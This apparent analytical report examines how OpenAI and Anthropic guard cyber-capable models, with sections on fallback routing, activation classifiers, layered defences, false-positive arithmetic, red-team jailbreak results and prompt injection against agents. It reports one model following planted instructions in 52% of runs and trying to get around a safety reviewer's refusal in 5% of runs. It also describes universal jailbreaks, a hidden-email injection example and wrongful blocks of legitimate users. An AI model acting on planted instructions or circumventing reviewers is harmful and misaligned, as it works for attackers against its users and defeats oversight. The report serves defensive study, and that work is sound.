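Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic argues is much better for the user than a refusal. Customers can set how flagged prompts are handled, and refusal is one of the options, according to *Behold Mythos!* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), people whose prompts were blocked in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, could decide for themselves whether to retry them on a less capable model.

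Fallback is only as safe as the weaker model that receives the request. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a general description of each, CyberScoop reported. Its safeguards cut that to 1%. On a test of building complete exploits, it scored about 5 out of 16, while Mythos Preview scored close to 10. A user whose request falls back therefore gets a model that is weaker at the most dangerous work and has its own blocks.

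Because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no capability gain over it. That conclusion holds as long as the classifiers fire, but for an attacker who gets past them, the relevant comparison is with Mythos 5.1.

Fallback also makes mistaken blocks less harmful. Someone with a harmless question usually still gets a good answer, so Anthropic can block requests more readily than if each mistake ended in a refusal. But as the main model improves, users lose more by being switched to the fallback model. In Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, although blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. One possible reason is that Opus 5 is itself good at cyberattacks. In an Anthropic test with simplified defences, it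 produced working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 131 of 250 trials.

### How OpenAI screens Astra's answers

OpenAI uses two systems in addition to Astra's trained refusals. One checks for harmful content as the model produces it, and the other scans the messages in every conversation.

The first system uses activation classifiers, which, like Anthropic's probe, read the model's internal state. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6 and uses them in higher-risk settings. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise the text resumes. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore causes only a short wait. The disadvantage is that OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers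 for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

The scan of messages has two tiers. First, a fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, the areas in which OpenAI applies these extra safeguards. It combines activation classifiers with an updated version of an older topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. OpenAI trained the reasoner to identify which category in a detailed classification of threats, if any, an answer belongs to, and to block answers that count as high risk.

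The topic classifier would almost certainly recognise the web server request as cybersecurity. The safety reasoner would then have to distinguish between explaining a flaw, which helps the owner repair it, and supplying a finished attack. The reasoner's limits are tighter than those Astra learned in training. For users outside the trusted access programme, it blocks agents from searching for vulnerabilities at scale and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together.

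OpenAI and Anthropic use similar structures. Both screen everything with a check that takes little compute, read activations, and reserve a more compute-intensive language model for doubtful cases. They differ more in who faces stricter limits. Fable's classifiers apply the same broad limits to the general public, while OpenAI also varies the model's own refusals from account to account.

### Why layers must fail independently

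Developers call this approach defence in depth. No layer has to be perfect, because the next may stop a harmful request that gets past it. A second layer adds less protection if it misses the same requests as the first.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of harmful requests (0.1 × 0.1), but if they miss exactly the same requests, the combined rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds no protection. The chance that both miss a request is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. The second probability is harder to measure because it requires a collection of requests that got past the first layer. It can also be higher for a determined attacker's requests than for ordinary traffic, since an attacker keeps what works and discards the rest. Multiplying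 the layers' separate miss rates is therefore likely to overstate the protection.

Developers can try to reduce how often their safeguards fail on the same requests. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of making the two less likely to fail together. It does not say whether it did the same for cybersecurity. Giving the safeguards different information should also help. A classifier that reads the model's activations has different evidence from one that reads text, and a system that reviews many conversations can detect a pattern that no single answer reveals.

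*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an added safeguard can catch misuse that others miss. After Claude responds, Anthropic gives it a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra computing. Since June, the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

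On Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with another automated system, not the share of all real misuse that either system catches. The misuse that only self-assessment found is better evidence of its value, but Zhang and colleagues' summary does not give the amount. The self-assessment comes too late to block the answer it assesses, but its results help people decide what to investigate and help Anthropic improve its blocking classifiers.

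Layers of safeguards can also block different stages of an attack. OpenAI reasoned for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still prevent it after an attacker has completed one. Suppose an attack needs ten answers from the model, and each has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the chances are independent, all ten get through about once in a thousand attempts. If a jailbreak that works on the first step always works on the rest, all ten get through half the time. This is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, than about narrow ones.

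Two safeguard layers catch more attacks when their mistakes are unrelated, but they also block more harmless requests. Suppose each layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and either can block alone. Together they block almost 4% (1 − 0.98²) if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 2% if they make the same mistakes. A two-stage design avoids some of these wrongful blocks by having a more accurate second stage check the requests the first stage flags, and letting it overrule the first before anything is blocked.

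### The arithmetic of false positives

Even an accurate classifier will block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. The following figures are invented to show the effect.

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests (0.1%) are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 20 mistaken blocks for every correct one.

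| Hypothetical case | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 990 | 10 | 19,980 |
| Classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests | 999 | 1 | 19,980 |
| Classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests | 990 | 10 | 999 |
| Only 0.01% of requests are harmful | 99 | 1 | 19,998 |

Ordinary users benefit greatly when a classifier flags fewer harmless requests, but not when it catches more harmful ones. Even if the rate of flagging harmless requests were cut to a twentieth of its original value, half of all blocks would be mistakes. If misuse becomes rarer, the same classifier makes more mistaken blocks for each correct one, about 200 in the last case.

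A developer may still be right to block requests that are probably harmless. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if the classifier lets a harmful one through, and *C* the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a missed request does 200 times as much damage as a mistaken block, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces *C*. If it halves *C*, the threshold drops to about 0.25%, and the developer can justify a wider safety margin. However, nobody knows *H* precisely, and *C* falls mostly on people who don't choose the threshold.

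### What blocking has cost users

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. It also covers biology, chemistry and suspected distillation as well as cybersecurity, and it counts sessions, which may contain many requests. The share of requests that Anthropic's cyber classifiers wrongly blocked could therefore be far lower.

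Anthropic did not say how many more false positives its new classifier caused in coding and debugging after the June dispute. The company lists debugging as a benign use, so these blocks were mistakes under its own rules.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI admitted that this could cause friction for legitimate users. It later reported how Astra performed on simulated attacks of the kind that companies authorise against themselves. Astra completed 7.4% of the tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak's permissions, which gives some idea of how much dual-use work the ordinary safeguards prevent.

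Most of those failures are blocks that OpenAI intended. Anthropic's reports have the same complication, because the Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If the classifier blocked a penetration tester with a signed contract, the tester would consider the request legitimate, but the block would not count as a false positive because Anthropic means to block penetration testing by the general public.

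When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it began allowing its public model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model is still not allowed to look for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic considers searching binaries more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. Someone who sent Fable 5.1 the web server's code could therefore expect help finding the flaw but not writing the exploit.

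Anthropic also tried to reduce mistaken blocks on plainly defensive work such as secure coding, repairing known flaws and responding to incidents. To measure the effect, it sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic attributes the remaining strictness to a wide safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks. The test is reasonable, but one automated system judged which sessions another should have allowed, so the result would miss any blind spots they share.

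According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the changes could reduce cyber interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early testing, and blocks of all kinds by about 55%. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. If both 60% reductions had been measured the same way, only about a sixth of the original cyber blocks would remain. The true share may be quite different, because the earlier figure describes what some users could see, while the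 later one comes from tests across three of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but the fall in blocks cannot confirm this. In the hypothetical million requests, a 60% reduction would remove about 12,600 blocks. At least 11,600 of those would be mistaken blocks, because only 990 blocks were correct to begin with, so legitimate users would clearly be better off. But the classifier could also have stopped catching harmful requests altogether, since correct blocks made up less than 5% of the total. Only attacks on the safeguard would show whether it has become more precise or just more lenient.

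## What red-team tests of cyber safeguards have found

Red-teaming means attacking a system's safeguards with the developer's permission, to find and repair weaknesses. Developers do some of this themselves and also bring in private security firms, members of the public who compete for prizes, and the AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards as well as capabilities. The results depend heavily on the conditions of each test. A team that breaks a safeguard in six hours may have had access that no criminal would get, and an unsuccessful test may have lasted only a few days.

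### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak obtained content that broke OpenAI's rules for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. The published result does not cover whether that content would have worked in a real attack.

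OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received, so OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without outside confirmation that the institute's jailbreak had stopped working. OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside testers, and reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns.

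For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, the institute and OpenAI worked in rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked it again. Its testers had "grey-box" access, a partial view of the system's inner workings. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could read the reasoning of the safety reasoner (the slower model that decides what to block) and the exact wording of its policy, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

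The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, starting on 3 June, with similar visibility into the safeguards. An attack had to produce prohibited output on several test examples to count as universal. OpenAI then tried the attacks on longer tasks, because it considers jailbreaks that work on such tasks the most important to block. It says it dealt with all of the firms' findings before launch, but does not say how many there were.

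OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a processor widely used for AI. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after repairs, though the second figure applies only to that attack. The institute still expected human experts to find more jailbreaks.

### Fable 5

Before it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic decided that the model's safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. To test them, it wrote a series of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or creating ransomware. It chose tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked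 the skill.

Most of the tests used these tasks, although many of the testers attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; later, several steps of some agent tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
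| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another approach | A working exploit for one Firefox flaw, and success on some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
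| 10a Labs | Similar classifiers | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Included trying 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

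The 100,000 attempts came from a public contest run with Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic estimates that they took 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants had no programming access to the model, so they could not use heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The contest is good evidence that casual attackers would struggle, but weaker evidence about how a skilled team with its own tools would fare.

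The private contest did target Fable 5, but it was short, and Anthropic's checks on participants limited the number of attempts. Anthropic later continued it as paid hourly work, partly because it worried that people would lose interest in such a difficult task. Both successes in the public contest were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each needed work specific to that task.

The institute's result is less reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They had not achieved reliable success on long agent tasks after about two more days, but that is less than the "several days" that Anthropic expected. When Fable 5 went on sale, the institute was still modifying the attack and thought the modified version might succeed.

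The unnamed partner, by contrast, got nothing from single harmful requests, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks. The two results are consistent if the safeguards reliably stop known attacks but not new ones that experts design to defeat them.

Whether the institute found a "universal" jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic's definition requires an attack to unblock most or all cyber tasks, which the institute's attack did not do, but the attack might have passed OpenAI's initial test for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's definition may explain why the company could say at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

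A method that works on one system may not work on another, as Trajectory Labs' second attempt shows. In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to Opus 4.8 with the Fable-style safeguards. It got some single answers and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

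Anthropic's automated test provides the cleanest comparison between models because it used the same attacker and tasks for each. The attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals, could try again after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards.

This is a large improvement, but it may not all come from better resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block more dual-use work than the Opus models do, so Opus 4.8 may have done some tasks on request that Fable 5 did only after a jailbreak. The attacker was also an older and weaker model than its target, and a stronger attacker might do better.

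### Fable 5.1

The test results for Fable 5.1, released in September, look better still. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Anthropic reports that the firm found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in all 11 the model had done only what Anthropic's policy allows. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model that supplied the critical steps.

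Anthropic expects that less capable models could have managed about as much without Fable 5.1, in which case the attacker gained little or nothing. But it reports no test of this, though it could have run the weaker model alone on the same four tasks.

Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on tasks the firm had written. In 24 scenarios involving known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, but not to produce a working exploit. It also tried 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

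Some of this apparent progress comes from Anthropic's looser rules on finding vulnerabilities in source code, under which fewer answers count as jailbreaks. When Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify a flaw, Anthropic counted this as permitted behaviour. The same answer from Fable 5 might have counted as a minor jailbreak.

Anthropic also reran its automated test after removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer model to check for cheating. These changes mean the earlier 5% is not comparable with the new scores, so Anthropic retested Fable 5 under the new conditions and found the two models about equally robust. This is probably the fairest summary of the change between the versions, and it indicates a smaller change than the outside firms' results might suggest.

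The AI Security Institute is not on the list of testers. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a report that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing, which it had not done with any earlier model. The published evidence on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, therefore includes nothing from the team that had made the most progress against Fable 5.

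### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals by giving the model a fixed set of adversarial prompts, without the classifiers that protect the public version, and counting how often it refused. On cyber prompts, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.0% for GPT-5.5. The statistical uncertainty is about three percentage points either way for Astra and five for the older models, so chance is very unlikely to explain Astra's higher rate.

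The choice of prompts can explain some of the gap between Astra and earlier GPT models. OpenAI had instructed other AI models to write prompts that would jailbreak the earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's habits. But Astra still had an advantage, because the attacks were aimed at its predecessors.

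A model can also have a high refusal rate because it tends to refuse even legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect this broader tendency to refuse.

Real attackers can also try again. If each prompt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 25 prompts works is about 89% (1 − 0.915²⁵). Real attempts are not independent, but a model that refuses nine prompts in ten can still fail against a patient attacker. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

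OpenAI then tested the model and its safeguards together. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced exploits that counted as successes on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws, and systematic variations on known attacks also failed. But searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that obtained help developing exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them. It does not say how many of these jailbreaks were found or how far the help went.

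Four private firms also attacked Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to obtain behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the relevant work. OpenAI tested that ability on part of ExploitBench and then on the whole set. The result does not rule out attacks that obtained prohibited answers but ruined the model's ability to write exploits, since those would not have counted.

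Different access may explain why OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks when the firms did not. Much of the internal testing used Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. The jailbreaks OpenAI found may also have fallen short of the criteria it set for the firms.

### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

A jailbreak can get past every block and still be of little use, because the model has to deal with the jailbreak as well as the task and may do the task less well. A tester who checks only whether the model answered could mistake a useless exploit, presented confidently, for a serious failure of the safeguards.

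Testers can measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability by switching off the blocks and giving the model the same tasks with and without the jailbreak. OpenAI did this with the best jailbreak from its automated search of GPT-5.6, using CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.6% of tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so anyone who could get it past the blocks would have had access to nearly all of that ability.

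With the blocks on, that jailbreak initially succeeded on only 10% of tasks. Each task can take hundreds of actions, and the attacker has to avoid a block throughout. A safeguard with a 1% chance of catching each action, independently of the others, would stop about 87% of tasks that need 200 actions (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). This helps to explain why the institute got single answers from Fable 5 much sooner than it made progress on long tasks. It is also why the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that completed long tasks were so serious, especially since they too appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks.

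Anthropic's tests leave more doubt about how much ability a model retains after a jailbreak. Older models could already do the tasks, so a success shows that the attacker got past the safeguards, but not that the attacker obtained the skills that set Fable 5 apart. In Anthropic's test of exploiting Firefox flaws under simplified defences, the unrestricted version of Fable 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If a jailbreak reduced Fable 5 to the level of Opus 4.8, an attacker could still complete many of Anthropic's tasks but would gain little beyond what models already on sale offered.

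Scoring each task as a success or a failure can also hide partial help. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards monitoring the runs and nobody trying to evade them. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model's output up to that point might have been worthless or might have given an attacker a useful start, and a count of completed tasks would not show which.

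### Why the results cannot be ranked

The times reported in these tests are not a reliable ranking of the models' robustness, because the tests measured different things. Six hours of work on GPT-5.5 produced a jailbreak that worked on every request, including agent tasks, while the first few hours on Fable 5 produced answers to single questions. Fable 5.1 lasted at least 74 hours, but that test involved a different team, different tasks and a different policy. The AI Security Institute warned that the time and effort it spent on Fable 5 did not measure the model's relative robustness, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

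The time testers take to break a safeguard is a poor measure of its strength in other ways. Inside access shortens the search, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than the institute did with GPT-5.6. But outsiders have no deadline, and there are many more of them. Experienced testers also reuse methods from earlier models, and nobody counts the months spent developing those methods. When a team finds nothing, the hours it spent are only a minimum for how long that team would need on those tasks.

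The percentages also measure different things. Astra's 91.5% is the share of single-prompt attacks that the model refused without its other safeguards. Fable 5's 5% is the share of tasks that an attacker completed against the whole deployed system with up to 400 turns. Comparing Astra's implied 8.5% failure rate with Fable 5's 5% therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 is safer.

Testing a deployed system's parts separately doesn't show how well the whole system performs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of OpenAI's adversarial cyber prompts, while its monitoring system flagged 80.6% of a different set of difficult cyber examples. The two failure rates can't be multiplied to conclude that about 8% of attacks would get through, because the sets of examples differ and the two layers may not fail independently.

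Comparisons are more informative when one attacker uses the same methods on several targets, as in Anthropic's automated tests. But these tests compare only the models that a company chose to include, and neither company has published one that covers the other's deployed safeguards as well as its own.

### Expert effort, rising costs and repair

This evidence could mean that enough expert effort will defeat any safeguard. The institute broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, broke those on GPT-5.6 in every round, and made partial progress against those on Fable 5 in a few days. The developers largely agree. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic thinks ruling them out is probably impossible.

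The other reading is that this is true, but safeguards still protect people if jailbreaks take a lot of work to find and developers fix them quickly. There is good evidence that attacks have become harder for people without exceptional skill or access. The public contest produced only two narrow successes, publicly known jailbreaks got nothing from Fable 5, and an automated attacker that succeeded on most tasks with the Opus models nearly always failed with Fable 5.

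The evidence that safeguards have become harder for the best attackers to break is much weaker. The institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, though it had extensive inside access in the second case. These results show no clear increase in difficulty. Needing several days of expert work would put off most petty criminals, but a government agency or a well-funded criminal group could easily spend that time on a valuable target.

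Only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to do the work of finding it. If that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer responds, so how quickly developers fix a jailbreak matters as much as how hard it is to find. OpenAI has a rapid-response team that works around the clock. Anthropic's repair after the June order took 18 days, during which Fable 5 was offline. That would have been a long time if the model had still been on sale while a severe jailbreak was circulating.

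Repairs seem to last. Old cyber jailbreaks and variations on them failed to produce qualifying exploits from Astra, so attackers cannot simply reuse what worked on an earlier OpenAI model. But the institute kept finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had repaired the previous ones, and OpenAI found new ones for Astra in its own searches. A developer can also repair only the jailbreaks it knows about, and criminals and spies, unlike red-teamers who report their findings, have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret and use it sparingly.

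The second reading is therefore a good reason to expect less misuse overall, but it doesn't justify assuming that no capable group will get through. Fewer successful jailbreaks should mean less routine crime using these models. But the worst cases in OpenAI's threat model, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, might require only one group to succeed.

Better evidence would come from one expert team attacking successive models with the same access and the same tasks. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate because it has already tested models from both companies. But the system cards for Astra and Fable 5.1 report no jailbreak-testing results from the institute. The most favourable published results therefore come from tests without the team that had previously done the most to break the safeguards.

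## Prompt injection against agents that have cyber capability

In a prompt injection, the attacker and the user are different people, whereas a red-teamer who jailbreaks a model is also its user. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and an agent that follows them acts for the attacker with its user's account, files and permissions.

Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An agent that has to summarise the inbox will read this email along with the rest. If it mistakes the hidden text for its user's wishes, it sends the messages out. One email can go to a thousand inboxes, so the attacker does not have to choose a victim.

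### Direct and indirect attacks

OpenAI tests for two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions from OpenAI or from the company that built the product. In an indirect attack, instructions in third-party content redirect the agent away from what its user wanted. Direct attacks overlap with jailbreaks, but the rules they break may have nothing to do with harm. For example, a user might get a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's refund policy without obtaining anything dangerous.

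Indirect attacks have been harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. One likely reason is that an agent has to read third-party material, such as emails or source code, to do its job, and this material often contains legitimate instructions, such as how to install a program. An outsider who cannot type into a vetted organisation's agent can only attack it indirectly.

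Security engineers knew about a version of this problem long before language models existed. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected area because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same area. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy" because it has authority for one purpose and someone tricks it into using that authority for another.

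Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the request that needs it, so that the compiler would have saved the user's output using only the user's rights. This helps with agents too, but it cannot solve the whole problem, because a language model receives both its user's request and an attacker's planted instructions as text and has to infer which to follow.

### What an outsider could gain from a vetted user's agent

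The number of agents worth hijacking is probably growing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity work can now apply for Mythos through an expanded Cyber Verification Program.

Agents that do security work are hard to protect from prompt injection because they read material that attackers wrote, such as malicious programs and suspicious emails, and often need permission to run code and probe other machines. An injected instruction to break into a server, which would stand out in the work of an accountant's agent, looks like an ordinary task for a penetration tester's agent. The classifiers that would block it for the general public may also be switched off for that agent.

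A successful injection could give the attacker some influence over what such an agent does and expose its work, which may include unpatched vulnerabilities. It would not give the attacker ongoing access to the model. The attacker could not log in, would see only what the agent sent out, and would lose control when the agent finished its task or its owner stopped it. The main exception is an agent that leaks login credentials, since the attacker could then use the account directly.

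Prompt injection is a poor way to get sustained use of a restricted model. In the AI Security Institute's simulated intrusions, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. If an agent used close to that many on an attacker's task, its owner would have a good chance of noticing. The danger to the owner is more immediate, because the agent may already have access to the owner's network and secrets, and one action may be enough to cause harm.

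The published measurements of how often planted instructions redirect an agent come from simulated tasks. They don't show how often anyone has tried this on a vetted security team, or how often such attempts have succeeded.

OpenAI based one of these tests partly on the Hugging Face break-in, though that was not an injection by an outsider. The company wanted to know what happens when agents with separate tasks find each other and exchange messages. It gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board full of instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often Sol would follow such instructions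 in ordinary use.

### Training the model to resist

The first defence is to train the model to prioritise instructions by their source. The developer's rules come first, then those of the company running the product, then the user's. Text that the agent comes across while working has no authority of its own. If an email contains an instruction, the agent should treat that instruction as information about what the email says rather than a command to follow.

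Developers then train the model against attacks on this ordering, which is a form of adversarial training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red for this. An agent that stopped whenever it saw an instruction would be safe but useless, so OpenAI trains its models to resist the malicious instructions and still complete the legitimate task.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This makes it useful for training, because it exposes the defending model to strong attacks. Benchmarks built from human-written attacks may therefore understate what an automated attacker can do.

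### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training reduces the chance that an agent follows a planted instruction. Other measures limit the damage when it does, and some of them work whether or not the model detects the injection.

The oldest of these defenses is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act on its user's behalf is exposed to prompt injection, so an owner can reduce the risk by separating those abilities. For example, an agent that examines suspicious files does not need the company's passwords. The owner can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot reach other machines. Restricting outgoing connections to addresses the owner has approved makes it harder for the agent to leak data.

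These limits are harder to apply to offensive security work, because a penetration tester's agent has to connect to other people's systems and run exploits on them. Its owner can restrict it to the systems the client has agreed to have tested, but a hijacked agent could still do a lot of harm within that boundary.

Another defence is to require the user's approval before consequential actions. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which lists when they must stop and ask, such as before making a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate was already low. Astra's rate of disclosing data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

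That test measured accidents, not injections, so it gives only indirect evidence about injection. It does point to a weakness in the policy, which is itself a set of instructions to the model. An agent that has mistaken an attacker's wishes for its user's may not ask.

A check outside the model avoids this problem. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks any it judges unsafe. The agent still has to accept the decision. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, while Astra never did.

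Anthropic's injection probes inspect what an agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Together they make up "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### How well the defences work

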